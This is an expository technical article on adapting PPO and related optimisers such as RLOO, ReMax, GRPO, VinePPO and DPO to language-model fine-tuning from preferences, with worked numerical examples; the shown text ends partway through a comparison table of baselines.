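# Adapting PPO and related reinforcement learning optimisers to pairwise preferences and offline training on whole completions

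## How PPO fine-tunes a language model, and what it assumes

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, so it trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and its weights are then updated to make actions more likely if they earned more than expected and less likely if they earned less. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Within a few years it had become the standard optimiser for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of the text it writes.

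In RLHF the acting system is the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability to every possible completion $y$, meaning the whole text written in answer. Because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, that probability is a product over tokens:

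$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A good deal of the later argument about PPO turns on which side of this equation to treat as the action.

### The training pipeline

The usual pipeline goes back to work on summarisation and stylistic writing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave it the form that most people now copy or criticise. They hired 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

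The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the ordinary one for language modelling, counted over the completion only:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Reinforcement learning starts with two copies of the resulting model. It updates one, the policy, and keeps the other frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy has moved from it.

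Next comes the reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a finished completion and returns one number. People find it hard to grade a piece of writing on an absolute scale and easier to say which of two pieces is better, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt (about 33,000 prompts in all). Turning rankings into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

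$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the reward model $r_\phi$ then means making the observed choices as probable as possible. For a preferred completion $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

(Anyone checking these against the literature should know about two misprints. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, print the Bradley–Terry formula with the sign of the gap reversed, and Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, have a stray logarithm inside the loss.)

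The examples from here on use one prompt and four completions, A, B, C and D, which the reward model scores 3, 1, 0 and 0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$, A to C with probability $\sigma(3)=0.95$, and C to D with probability $\sigma(0)=0.5$. Adding 10 to all four scores changes neither these probabilities nor the loss, so the comparisons determine the differences between the scores of completions for one prompt but not their overall level.

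The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. It needs prompts but no human labels (InstructGPT used about 31,000), because the reward model stands in for the contractors. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over completions that the policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and $\beta$ sets its price. Without the penalty, Ahmadian and colleagues note, pushing up the reward model's score degrades the coherence of the text. In practice one folds the penalty into the reward of each sampled completion:

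$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has made completion A about 150 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a log ratio of 5. The penalty is then $0.1\times5=0.5$, which reduces A's reward from its raw score of 3 to 2.5. The examples below use the raw scores, without the penalty.

The procedure can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them, although most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the supervised models. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which largely explains why the procedure, including its use of PPO, spread.

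### From the policy gradient to the clipped loss

PPO is a stack of parts. The bottom one is the policy gradient, which answers an awkward question: how to improve the expected reward when the reward comes from a black box and nobody can differentiate through it. The trick is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Writing the expected reward as a sum over completions and applying the identity gives

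$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side requires only samples. The learner draws a completion, finds the direction in weight space that makes it more likely, and steps that way in proportion to its reward. (The KL penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.) Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the derivation for a sequence of actions. The probability of a whole game also includes the probabilities of the game's responses to each move, but those do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient, so the learner needs no model of the game. For text, the response is trivial because the new state is just the old text plus one token.

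The estimate is right on average and very noisy. Subtracting a baseline $b$, a guess at the reward made before seeing the completion, removes part of the noise for free:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because probabilities sum to one and so $\mathbb E[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ is zero. The benefit shows up in a toy policy that can write only the four completions A, B, C and D, has one adjustable weight for each, and currently picks each a quarter of the time. The expected score is 1. With no baseline, a single sample moves A's weight by 2.25 if it is A, by −0.25 if it is B, and by nothing if it is C or D. With a baseline of 1, the four possible moves are 1.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Both sets average 0.5, but the baseline cuts the variance from 1.03 to 0.34. It also changes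 the effect of sampling a bad completion such as C, which scores 0. The sample now makes C less likely, whereas without the baseline it would produce no update.

Games and robots add a complication, since an episode there contains hundreds or thousands of actions and the reward trickles in along the way. Each action needs its own verdict. The standard vocabulary comes in three letters. The value $V(s_t)$ is the total future reward to expect from state $s_t$ if the policy carries on as usual; $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the same quantity once the policy has taken action $a_t$; and the advantage is the difference,

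$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

so that a positive advantage marks an action better than the policy's habit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, observe that weighting the gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. The trouble is that nobody knows the advantage, and estimating it from the rewards that happened to follow an action gets worse as episodes lengthen, because the effect of one action is tangled up with the effects of all the others.

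Hence the critic, a second network trained to predict $V$. In PPO it learns by minimising the squared error $(V(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}})^2$ against the returns that followed. With a critic, an action can get its verdict before the delayed reward arrives. A robot's step is good if the critic predicts more after the step than before it. The quantity that captures this is the temporal-difference residual,

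$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks distant rewards (0.99 in the original PPO experiments, normally 1 for language models).

Relying on the critic has a price. A wrong critic yields a biased gradient, and bias is nastier than noise, since more samples do not cure it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper, lets the user choose how much to rely on it. The estimate is a fading sum of residuals:

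$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the next residual, so it has little variance but depends entirely on the critic. At $\lambda=1$ the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisy but, in the undiscounted case, unbiased however bad the critic is. Values in between introduce bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues needed the variance reduction because they were teaching simulated two-legged robots to run and to stand up, with up to 33 state dimensions and 10 actuators, and the learning took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

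Suppose completion A has three tokens. The critic predicts 1 after the prompt, 2 after the first token and 2.5 after the second, and the true score is 3. With $\gamma=1$, the residuals are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the tokens advantages of 2, 1 and 0.5, setting $\lambda=0$ gives 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the common choice $\lambda=0.95$ gives 1.93, 0.98 and 0.5. The choice between 0.95 and 1 hardly matters for three tokens, but it does for long texts. With $\lambda=0.95$, a residual at the end of a completion contributes to the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier with weight $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

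The parts so far make what the field calls an actor-critic method, and it has an expensive habit: each batch of experience supports one gradient step, after which the policy has changed and the batch is out of date. PPO's authors wanted several steps from each batch. The mathematical permission comes from importance sampling, which reweights each sample by how much likelier it is under the current policy than under the one that produced it. For a single action the weight is the probability ratio

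$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the quantity to maximise is the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling model, the version of the policy that generated the batch. It is easy to confuse with the reference model, which sits still for the entire run, whereas $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves up after every batch.

Without a constraint, the optimiser can raise this objective by inflating the ratio of any action with a positive advantage, far beyond the range where the old samples give reliable information about the new policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), PPO's predecessor, proves a lower bound on the true improvement. The bound is the reweighted objective minus a penalty that grows with the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the old and new policies. Total variation is half the sum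 of the absolute differences in probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for language models and notes that limiting the KL divergence also limits total variation, because $D_{\text{TV}}^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}$. For example, a KL divergence of 0.02, roughly what one PPO update produced on a simulated hopping robot, keeps total variation to at most 0.1.

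Enforcing such a limit exactly means solving a constrained problem with second-order approximations at every update, and the procedure does not get along with dropout or with networks that share weights between policy and critic. PPO replaces the constraint by a cheap substitute:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

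with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. The clip function cuts the ratio off at 0.8 and 1.2. Take an action with advantage 2 whose ratio has already risen to 1.5. The unclipped term is 3.0, the clipped term 2.4, and the minimum picks 2.4, which no longer changes with $\theta$; the gradient is zero and the push stops. Suppose instead that the same ratio of 1.5 belongs to an action with advantage −1. The terms are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum picks the unclipped −1.5, and the gradient goes on pulling the probability back down. So clipping switches off the update only where the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage recommends, and it never blocks a correction. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mechanism, fairly, as an approximation to a trust region. It removes an incentive and enforces nothing: a ratio can still drift outside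 the band because updates for other actions move the same weights. On the first gradient step of each batch, when every ratio equals exactly 1, clipping does nothing at all.

Taking many optimisation steps on the same data can cause what Schulman and colleagues call "destructively large policy updates". They tested clipping and KL penalties as remedies on seven simulated robots, with three random seeds each and ten passes over every batch. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, lowered by one robot that ended far worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best variant that penalised KL divergence from the old policy averaged 0.74.

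### One PPO iteration on text

Applied to a language model in the usual way, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. A PPO iteration samples a batch of prompts, has the policy write completions, and has the reward model score them. The reference model recomputes the probability of each token for the KL penalty. Every token then receives a reward,

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

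so that the human-derived score lands entirely on the last token. The critic, usually another full copy of the language model with a different output layer, predicts a value at each position; GAE turns rewards and values into advantages; and a few gradient steps on the clipped objective and the critic's squared error follow. Then $\pi_{\text{old}}$ becomes the new policy and the loop starts again. The procedure keeps four large networks in memory (policy, reference model, reward model, critic), which is one of the complaints that Ahmadian and colleagues open with.

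PPO depends on which model wrote its training completions. Training is on-policy if the current policy wrote the completions in the update, and off-policy if another model did, including an earlier version of the same policy. PPO is on-policy for its first gradient step on a batch and slightly off-policy from the second step on, which is why it needs the probability ratio. Lambert writes that policy-gradient methods in general are derived for on-policy data, but that practitioners mostly run them slightly off-policy, often because generation and training happen on separate machines whose copies of the weights get out of sync.

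Offline training is stricter than off-policy training because the dataset is fixed and the trainer samples and scores no new completions. If A, B, C and D come from last week's checkpoint, an update on them is off-policy, but the trainer can still sample a fifth completion and learn its score. In offline training, those four could be the whole dataset. The policy may then come to favour a completion about which the data contain no information, and nothing in the training will reveal the mistake. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) normally works offline, training the policy directly on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model or any sampling.

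### Where the assumptions break

PPO's designers included each part of the algorithm to solve a problem they met in games and robot control. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO is a poor match for language models from the start, because a pre-trained and supervised model, unlike a random network, already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Wu and colleagues identify another mismatch in the reward, which comes from comparisons and has no natural zero. The differences between the original experiments and language model fine-tuning are as follows.

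| PPO's design assumes | In games and robot control | In preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A weak starting policy | A randomly initialised network | A capable model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Reward along the way | Points or progress during the episode | One score after the last token |
| Few possible actions | Joystick moves, or up to about ten actuators | Tens of thousands of tokens at every step |
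| Rewards with a meaningful absolute level | Game score, distance covered | Scores fixed only up to a constant for each prompt |
| Cheap fresh experience | A simulator, run for a million steps or more | Text from a large model, scored by another; stored data may already exist |

A part of PPO is not necessarily harmful when the assumption behind it fails. Clipping that never triggers adds almost no overhead, but a critic that predicts badly uses memory and can bias every update. The table describes models that give one answer and stop. Lambert points out that models which call tools, run code and browse the web make separate decisions with long-term consequences, and some older techniques, particularly discounting, may become relevant again for them.

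## Choosing the action: each token or the whole completion

PPO assigns an advantage to each action and clips each action's probability ratio, so anyone who applies it to text has to decide whether an action is a single token or the whole completion.

In the token-level formulation, which the PPO iteration described above uses, writing is a sequential decision process with one action per token. In the completion-level formulation, the prompt is the only state and the whole completion is the only action, so the episode ends after one step. This is a contextual bandit problem, because the policy sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, and the action has no influence on which context comes next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token completions. The policy gradient can still be estimated without enumerating them, because the policy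 can sample a completion and compute its exact probability, and the estimate needs only these and the reward.

When a language model writes a plain answer, no one replies between tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that each token leads to the next state with probability 1, and that the reward model gives a reward only at the end. The finished text therefore records every state the policy passed through, and that reward depends only on the finished text, so one can treat the whole completion as a single action.

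Treating a whole completion as a single action predates chat models. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, traces the idea to interactive machine translation, where a system proposed a translated sentence, a user returned sparse and noisy feedback, and the system learned from it during use. Researchers there called the problem bandit structured prediction ("structured" because the single action, a sentence, has parts). Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between those systems and RLHF.

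### When both give the same update

The probability of a completion is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Taking the gradient and multiplying by one advantage, $R-b$, gives

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The left side is the policy gradient for one action, the completion. The right side is the same vector, written as the policy gradient for $T$ actions that all receive the same advantage. *Lecture 3* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows that this takes little code. The code adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, multiplies the sum by the advantage, and computes the gradient with automatic differentiation.

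Completion A from the earlier examples has a score of 3 and a baseline of 1, so its advantage is 2. Suppose the policy gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.625, whose product is 0.25. A completion-level learner raises $\log 0.25$ with weight 2. A token-level learner that gives each token the same advantage raises $\log 0.5$, $\log 0.8$ and $\log 0.625$, each with weight 2. Those three logarithms add up to $\log 0.25$, so treating the completion as one action does not by itself change how the model learns, nor does it change how the model generates text.

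### Where they part

The equality holds as long as the advantage is shared and nothing is clipped. A token-level learner can instead subtract a different baseline at each position. In the earlier example, the critic's predictions changed the advantages of A's three tokens from 2, 2, 2 to 2, 1, 0.5. Cai notes that such a baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. This holds at $\lambda=1$, but with a smaller $\lambda$ the critic's bias affects the average update.

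The KL penalty can enter in different places. Suppose A's total log ratio of 5 against the reference model splits into 4, 1 and 0 over its three tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, a completion-level learner subtracts 0.5 from the reward once and gives every token a return of 2.5. A token-level learner has penalties of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and subtracts from each token's return only the penalties from that token on, so the returns are 2.5, 2.9 and 3. The average update is again the same, because the penalties left out of a token's return depend only on the prefix before it. Lambert also describes making the penalty a separate term in the loss, where it does not enter the advantages.

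The choice of action matters more for probability ratios. PPO computes one ratio per token, whereas a strict completion-level algorithm would compute the product of those ratios. If 200 tokens each have a ratio of 1.01, every token is within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the ratio of the completion is 7.3. Clipping each token's ratio would have no effect here, whereas clipping the completion's ratio could stop the whole update.

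These choices can be made separately. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular descendant of PPO, uses one advantage for the whole completion but still clips token by token. The useful question for a practitioner is therefore whether it is worth estimating how good a partial text is.

### The case for one action per completion

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating each token as an action is unnecessary. People judge finished texts, and the KL penalties on the tokens before the last don't measure quality, so they see no reason to train a critic to value partial texts. To test this, they compared a token-level policy gradient that learned a baseline for each prefix with REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, applied to whole completions with a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The completion-level version matched or slightly beat the token-level version on win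 rates.

Wu and colleagues point out that labellers find it hard to compare anything smaller than a complete answer. They argue that if human feedback exists only for whole texts, PPO's method of distributing it over tokens adds complexity to both the network and the algorithm. They allow an exception for tasks such as mathematics, where a marker can give partial credit.

Both arguments are right about rewards, but a prefix can have a value without having a reward. The value of half an essay is the average score of the complete essays the policy would write from there, which is well defined even if no human ever grades half an essay. Whether estimating these values is worthwhile in practice depends on how much they differ between prefixes and how hard the differences are to estimate.

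The comparison by Ahmadian and colleagues leaves that open because it changed both the type of baseline and the choice of action. The texts were also short. On the dialogue data, with a Llama model, completions averaged 39 tokens for the token-level policy and 47 for the completion-level policy, so an early mistake had little later text to affect.

### One wrong step in ten

Long reasoning is different. Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem and gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from the prompt alone, it succeeds 60% of the time. In this attempt, step 3 is a substitution that raises the chance of success to 80%. Step 4 has a sign error, from which the model would recover only 10% of the time. Steps 5 to 9 apply correct algebra to the wrong equation, and step 10 states a wrong answer.

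| Step | Chance of success afterwards | One advantage for the completion | Outcome minus prefix value ($\lambda=1$) | Change in prefix value ($\lambda=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, routine | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3, useful substitution | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 4, sign error | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 5–9, correct algebra | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10, wrong answer | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

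Completion-level training penalises all ten steps equally, including the good substitution. A token-level learner with a perfect critic and $\lambda=1$ does not penalise the later algebra, but it still penalises step 3 because the outcome used to judge that step includes the later error. Only the last column shows a penalty for step 4 and a reward for step 3.

Completion-level training still works because the mistakes average out. Of all the completions that pass through step 3, 80% succeed and receive an advantage of 0.4, and 20% fail and receive −0.6. The mean is +0.2, which matches the figure in the last column. However, the shared advantage is noisy. Its standard deviation at step 3 is 0.4, twice the mean, and it takes 16 completions through that step to reduce the standard error to 0.1. That much noise may be acceptable for a short answer, but in a long solution every additional step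 that can go wrong adds to the noise on all the others.

Tool use and conversation make the problem worse. An agent that opens the wrong file in its second action and then works competently for an hour gets a single bad score for the whole transcript. Transitions are also no longer deterministic, because a search engine or a user supplies part of the text. The gradient is still valid if the sum over tokens excludes that text, but the policy no longer chooses the whole transcript, and the same decisions can earn different rewards in different runs.

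### Estimating prefix values by sampling

The last column of the table requires the value of each prefix. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, get it without a critic. Text has a convenience that most simulators lack: one can return to any earlier state by feeding the prefix back into the model. VinePPO does this at the boundary of every reasoning step, samples $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

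$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \eta_k\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it, and every token in the step gets this same advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values and do not enter the gradient. With the default $K=9$, the ten-step solution would need about 90 continuations, nine from the prompt and nine from each of the nine intermediate points.

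One of the VinePPO examples resembles the table. The problem gives $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. In its second step, the model tried to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. VinePPO gave that step −0.6 and every later step 0. In another example, an easy exercise on adding fractions, two harmless steps in a row got −0.3 and +0.4. Sampling noise may be the cause. Nine samples estimate a true chance of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.17, and one low estimate between the two steps would penalise the first and reward the second.

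For the 2025 machine learning conference version, the team trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). They tuned PPO first and then changed only its advantage estimates, so VinePPO ran with settings chosen for PPO. They also ran GRPO and RLOO, which compute the baseline from other completions of the same prompt and give every token in a completion the same advantage. Every method trained on 64 completions per question.

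VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a wider margin on the harder one. On MATH, the sampling made each training step slower, at 380 seconds against PPO's 80 for the small model and 583 against 312 for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps and a third of the time with the small model, and in 2.8 times fewer steps and two thirds of the time with the large one. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy each time. VinePPO also gained more accuracy for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to its leaving the many steps with an advantage of zero out of the loss, which avoids needless changes to the policy.

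The VinePPO paper attributes PPO's worse results to its critic, which was hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. The critic probably hurt PPO more through noise than through bias. The paper's tuned PPO used $\lambda=1$, where a bad critic cannot bias the average update, and VinePPO computes a step's advantage by averaging over many possible endings instead of relying on the one that happened.

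VinePPO provides the best evidence here that finer-grained credit assignment improves results. The comparison is clean against PPO but less so against GRPO and RLOO. The number of training completions was equal, but VinePPO also generated many more continuations, and the timing comparison covers only PPO. GRPO and RLOO might have closed some of the gap by using the same computation for more completions per prompt. The models were small, solutions stopped at 1,024 tokens, and a program could check each answer with almost no computation. With a learned reward model, every continuation would need a pass through another large network. An agent that has sent an email or altered a database also cannot return to an earlier state by rereading its transcript. So one advantage per completion is the sensible default for short answers that people judge as a whole, while long solutions with checkable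 answers justify the extra computation needed to estimate prefix values.

### Token-level credit in DPO

DPO looks like the purest completion-level method, since it learns from comparisons of whole texts. The reward it implicitly assigns to a completion is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, up to a constant for each prompt. This too splits into a sum over tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the terms mean. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and let $V^*(s)$ be the best achievable total from prefix $s$, penalty included. Then

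$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

which is the advantage of the token. Added up over a completion, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. Both completions in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels as well in the Bradley–Terry formula. A policy that fits the comparisons perfectly therefore contains an advantage for every token, although nobody labelled a token.

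The numbers differ from those VinePPO would give. If the chances in the ten-step example are those of the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, the sign error scores $0.1\times\log(0.1/0.8)=-0.21$, compared with −0.7 in the table. The optimal policy can still recover from a bad prefix by favouring the rare continuations that succeed, and it incurs only the KL penalty.

All this describes a perfect fit. Cai's expansion of the gradient shows that, during training, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred completion and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight. Cai also argues that the true reward is +1 for the preferred text and −1 for the rejected one, and that the log ratios are not rewards but only determine how much each pair counts. The two readings are mathematically compatible, but Cai's shows where token-level credit would have to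 come from. If two completions share an opening, the updates to its tokens cancel exactly. After they diverge, nothing cancels within the pair, so the model has to learn from many other pairs which differences mattered.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for such credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and planted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The per-token rewards changed mainly at the planted errors. The researchers call this result qualitative, and a handful of examples cannot show how often it holds. They also generated summaries by beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable at each step. With five beams, win rates rose by 10–15% on 256 test prompts, as the theory predicts if probability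 under a DPO policy tracks reward. With more than five, the summaries grew far too long and the win rate fell. The gain is weak evidence about credit, because beam search can also help models that were not trained by DPO.

Later methods build on the token-level approach. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses a DPO model to estimate token rewards, assuming that a completion's reward is a weighted sum of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also lists token-level DPO, which was developed because ordinary DPO regularises the policy only at the level of the whole response.

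Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full transcripts could teach web-browsing agents how to explore, but they leave testing this to others. Their derivation does not quite cover this case. The values cancel along a completion because each token determines the next state, and that condition fails when the transcript includes a search result or a user's reply.

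## Judging a completion: a learned critic or other samples

A policy gradient needs a good baseline whether the action is a token or a whole completion. PPO learns its baseline with a critic. The main alternative is to sample several completions for each prompt from the policy and compare each one with the others. Methods without a critic became popular from 2024, but since 2025 several groups have gone back to training a critic.

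### What a critic costs

PPO keeps four large networks in memory but trains only the policy and the critic, so the critic needs memory for gradients and optimiser state as well as for weights. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that the critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training. Lambert mentions that another deterrent to using a critic was that research had not established how to train a good value function from a language model.

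When $\lambda$ is below 1, a critic's mistakes also bias the update, and rearranging the GAE sum shows where they enter. With $\gamma=1$, no KL penalty and a single score $R$ after the last token, it becomes

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

An error in $V(s_t)$ adds only noise, because that prediction is made before the token being evaluated. The predictions in the sum are made after the token, so if the critic overrates the prefixes that follow it, the update favours it. The sum vanishes at $\lambda=1$, but at the usual 0.95, for early tokens in a long text, it almost completely outweighs the actual score.

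Many critics also start with a systematic bias. Researchers commonly initialise the critic from the reward model, since both read text and return a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this harms training when a model writes a long chain of thought (reasoning set out before the answer). A reward model has learned to score only finished texts, and it tends to give an unfinished text a lower score the earlier it breaks off. A critic copied from it therefore predicts a rising value as the text goes on, which inflates the advantages of early tokens. In their experiments, the model's outputs became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell.

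A toy case shows how the bias can shorten texts. Suppose a text receives an average reward of 0.5 whether it stops after 50 tokens or after 100. The critic predicts −0.5 after the prompt, and its prediction rises by 0.01 per token, reaching 0 after 50 tokens. Stopping there has an average advantage of $0.5-0=0.5$. Continuing produces 50 residuals of 0.01, but with $\lambda=0.95$ later residuals get less weight, so the weighted sum is only 0.18. The update therefore favours stopping, even though the two choices are equally good. At $\lambda=1$ both have an advantage of 0.5, so the update favours neither.

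### Baselines without a critic

The cheapest substitute is a moving average of all the rewards seen so far in training:

$$b_{\text{MA}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}R(x^s,y^s)$$

Using the average reward across all prompts as a baseline requires no additional text or network. But the baseline is the same for every prompt, so if answers to one prompt usually score 5 and the average is 2, training makes even a poor answer to that prompt more likely. These effects average out over many samples, but they add noise to the updates.

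REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) makes the baseline specific to the prompt. The policy writes $k$ completions, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other $k-1$:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

For the completions A, B, C and D, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline for A is $(1+0+0)/3=0.33$ and its advantage is 2.67. B's baseline is 1, so its advantage is 0. C and D each have an advantage of −1.33. Leaving a completion's own score out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that completion and the gradient unbiased. (The sum in Ahmadian and colleagues' paper has $j\ne k$ where it should have $j\ne i$.) Ahmadian and colleagues point out that with two completions, the update raises the log-probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one by the same amount, in proportion to the gap between their scores.

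ReMax gets by with one extra completion. The policy writes a text greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and the reward of that text becomes the baseline for the sampled ones. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula:

$$b(x)=r(x,\bar y),\qquad \bar y_t\in\arg\max\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,\bar y_{<t})$$

The greedy completion does not depend on which completion the policy samples, so the gradient again stays unbiased. But the greedy completion may not be of average quality. If it is A, every other completion gets a negative advantage. Researchers still run ReMax for comparison. *SPPO* (2026) does so on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

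GRPO subtracts the mean reward $\bar R$ of the whole group of $G$ completions and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") leaves out the division:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R},\qquad A_i^{\text{Dr}}=R_i-\bar R$$

In the example the mean is 1 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.5}=1.22$.

| Baseline | A (3) | B (1) | C (0) | D (0) | Additional text |
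|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, standing at 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | None |
| ReMax, if the greedy completion is A | 0 | −2 | −3 | −3 | One greedy completion per prompt |
| RLOO | 2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 | Several completions per prompt |
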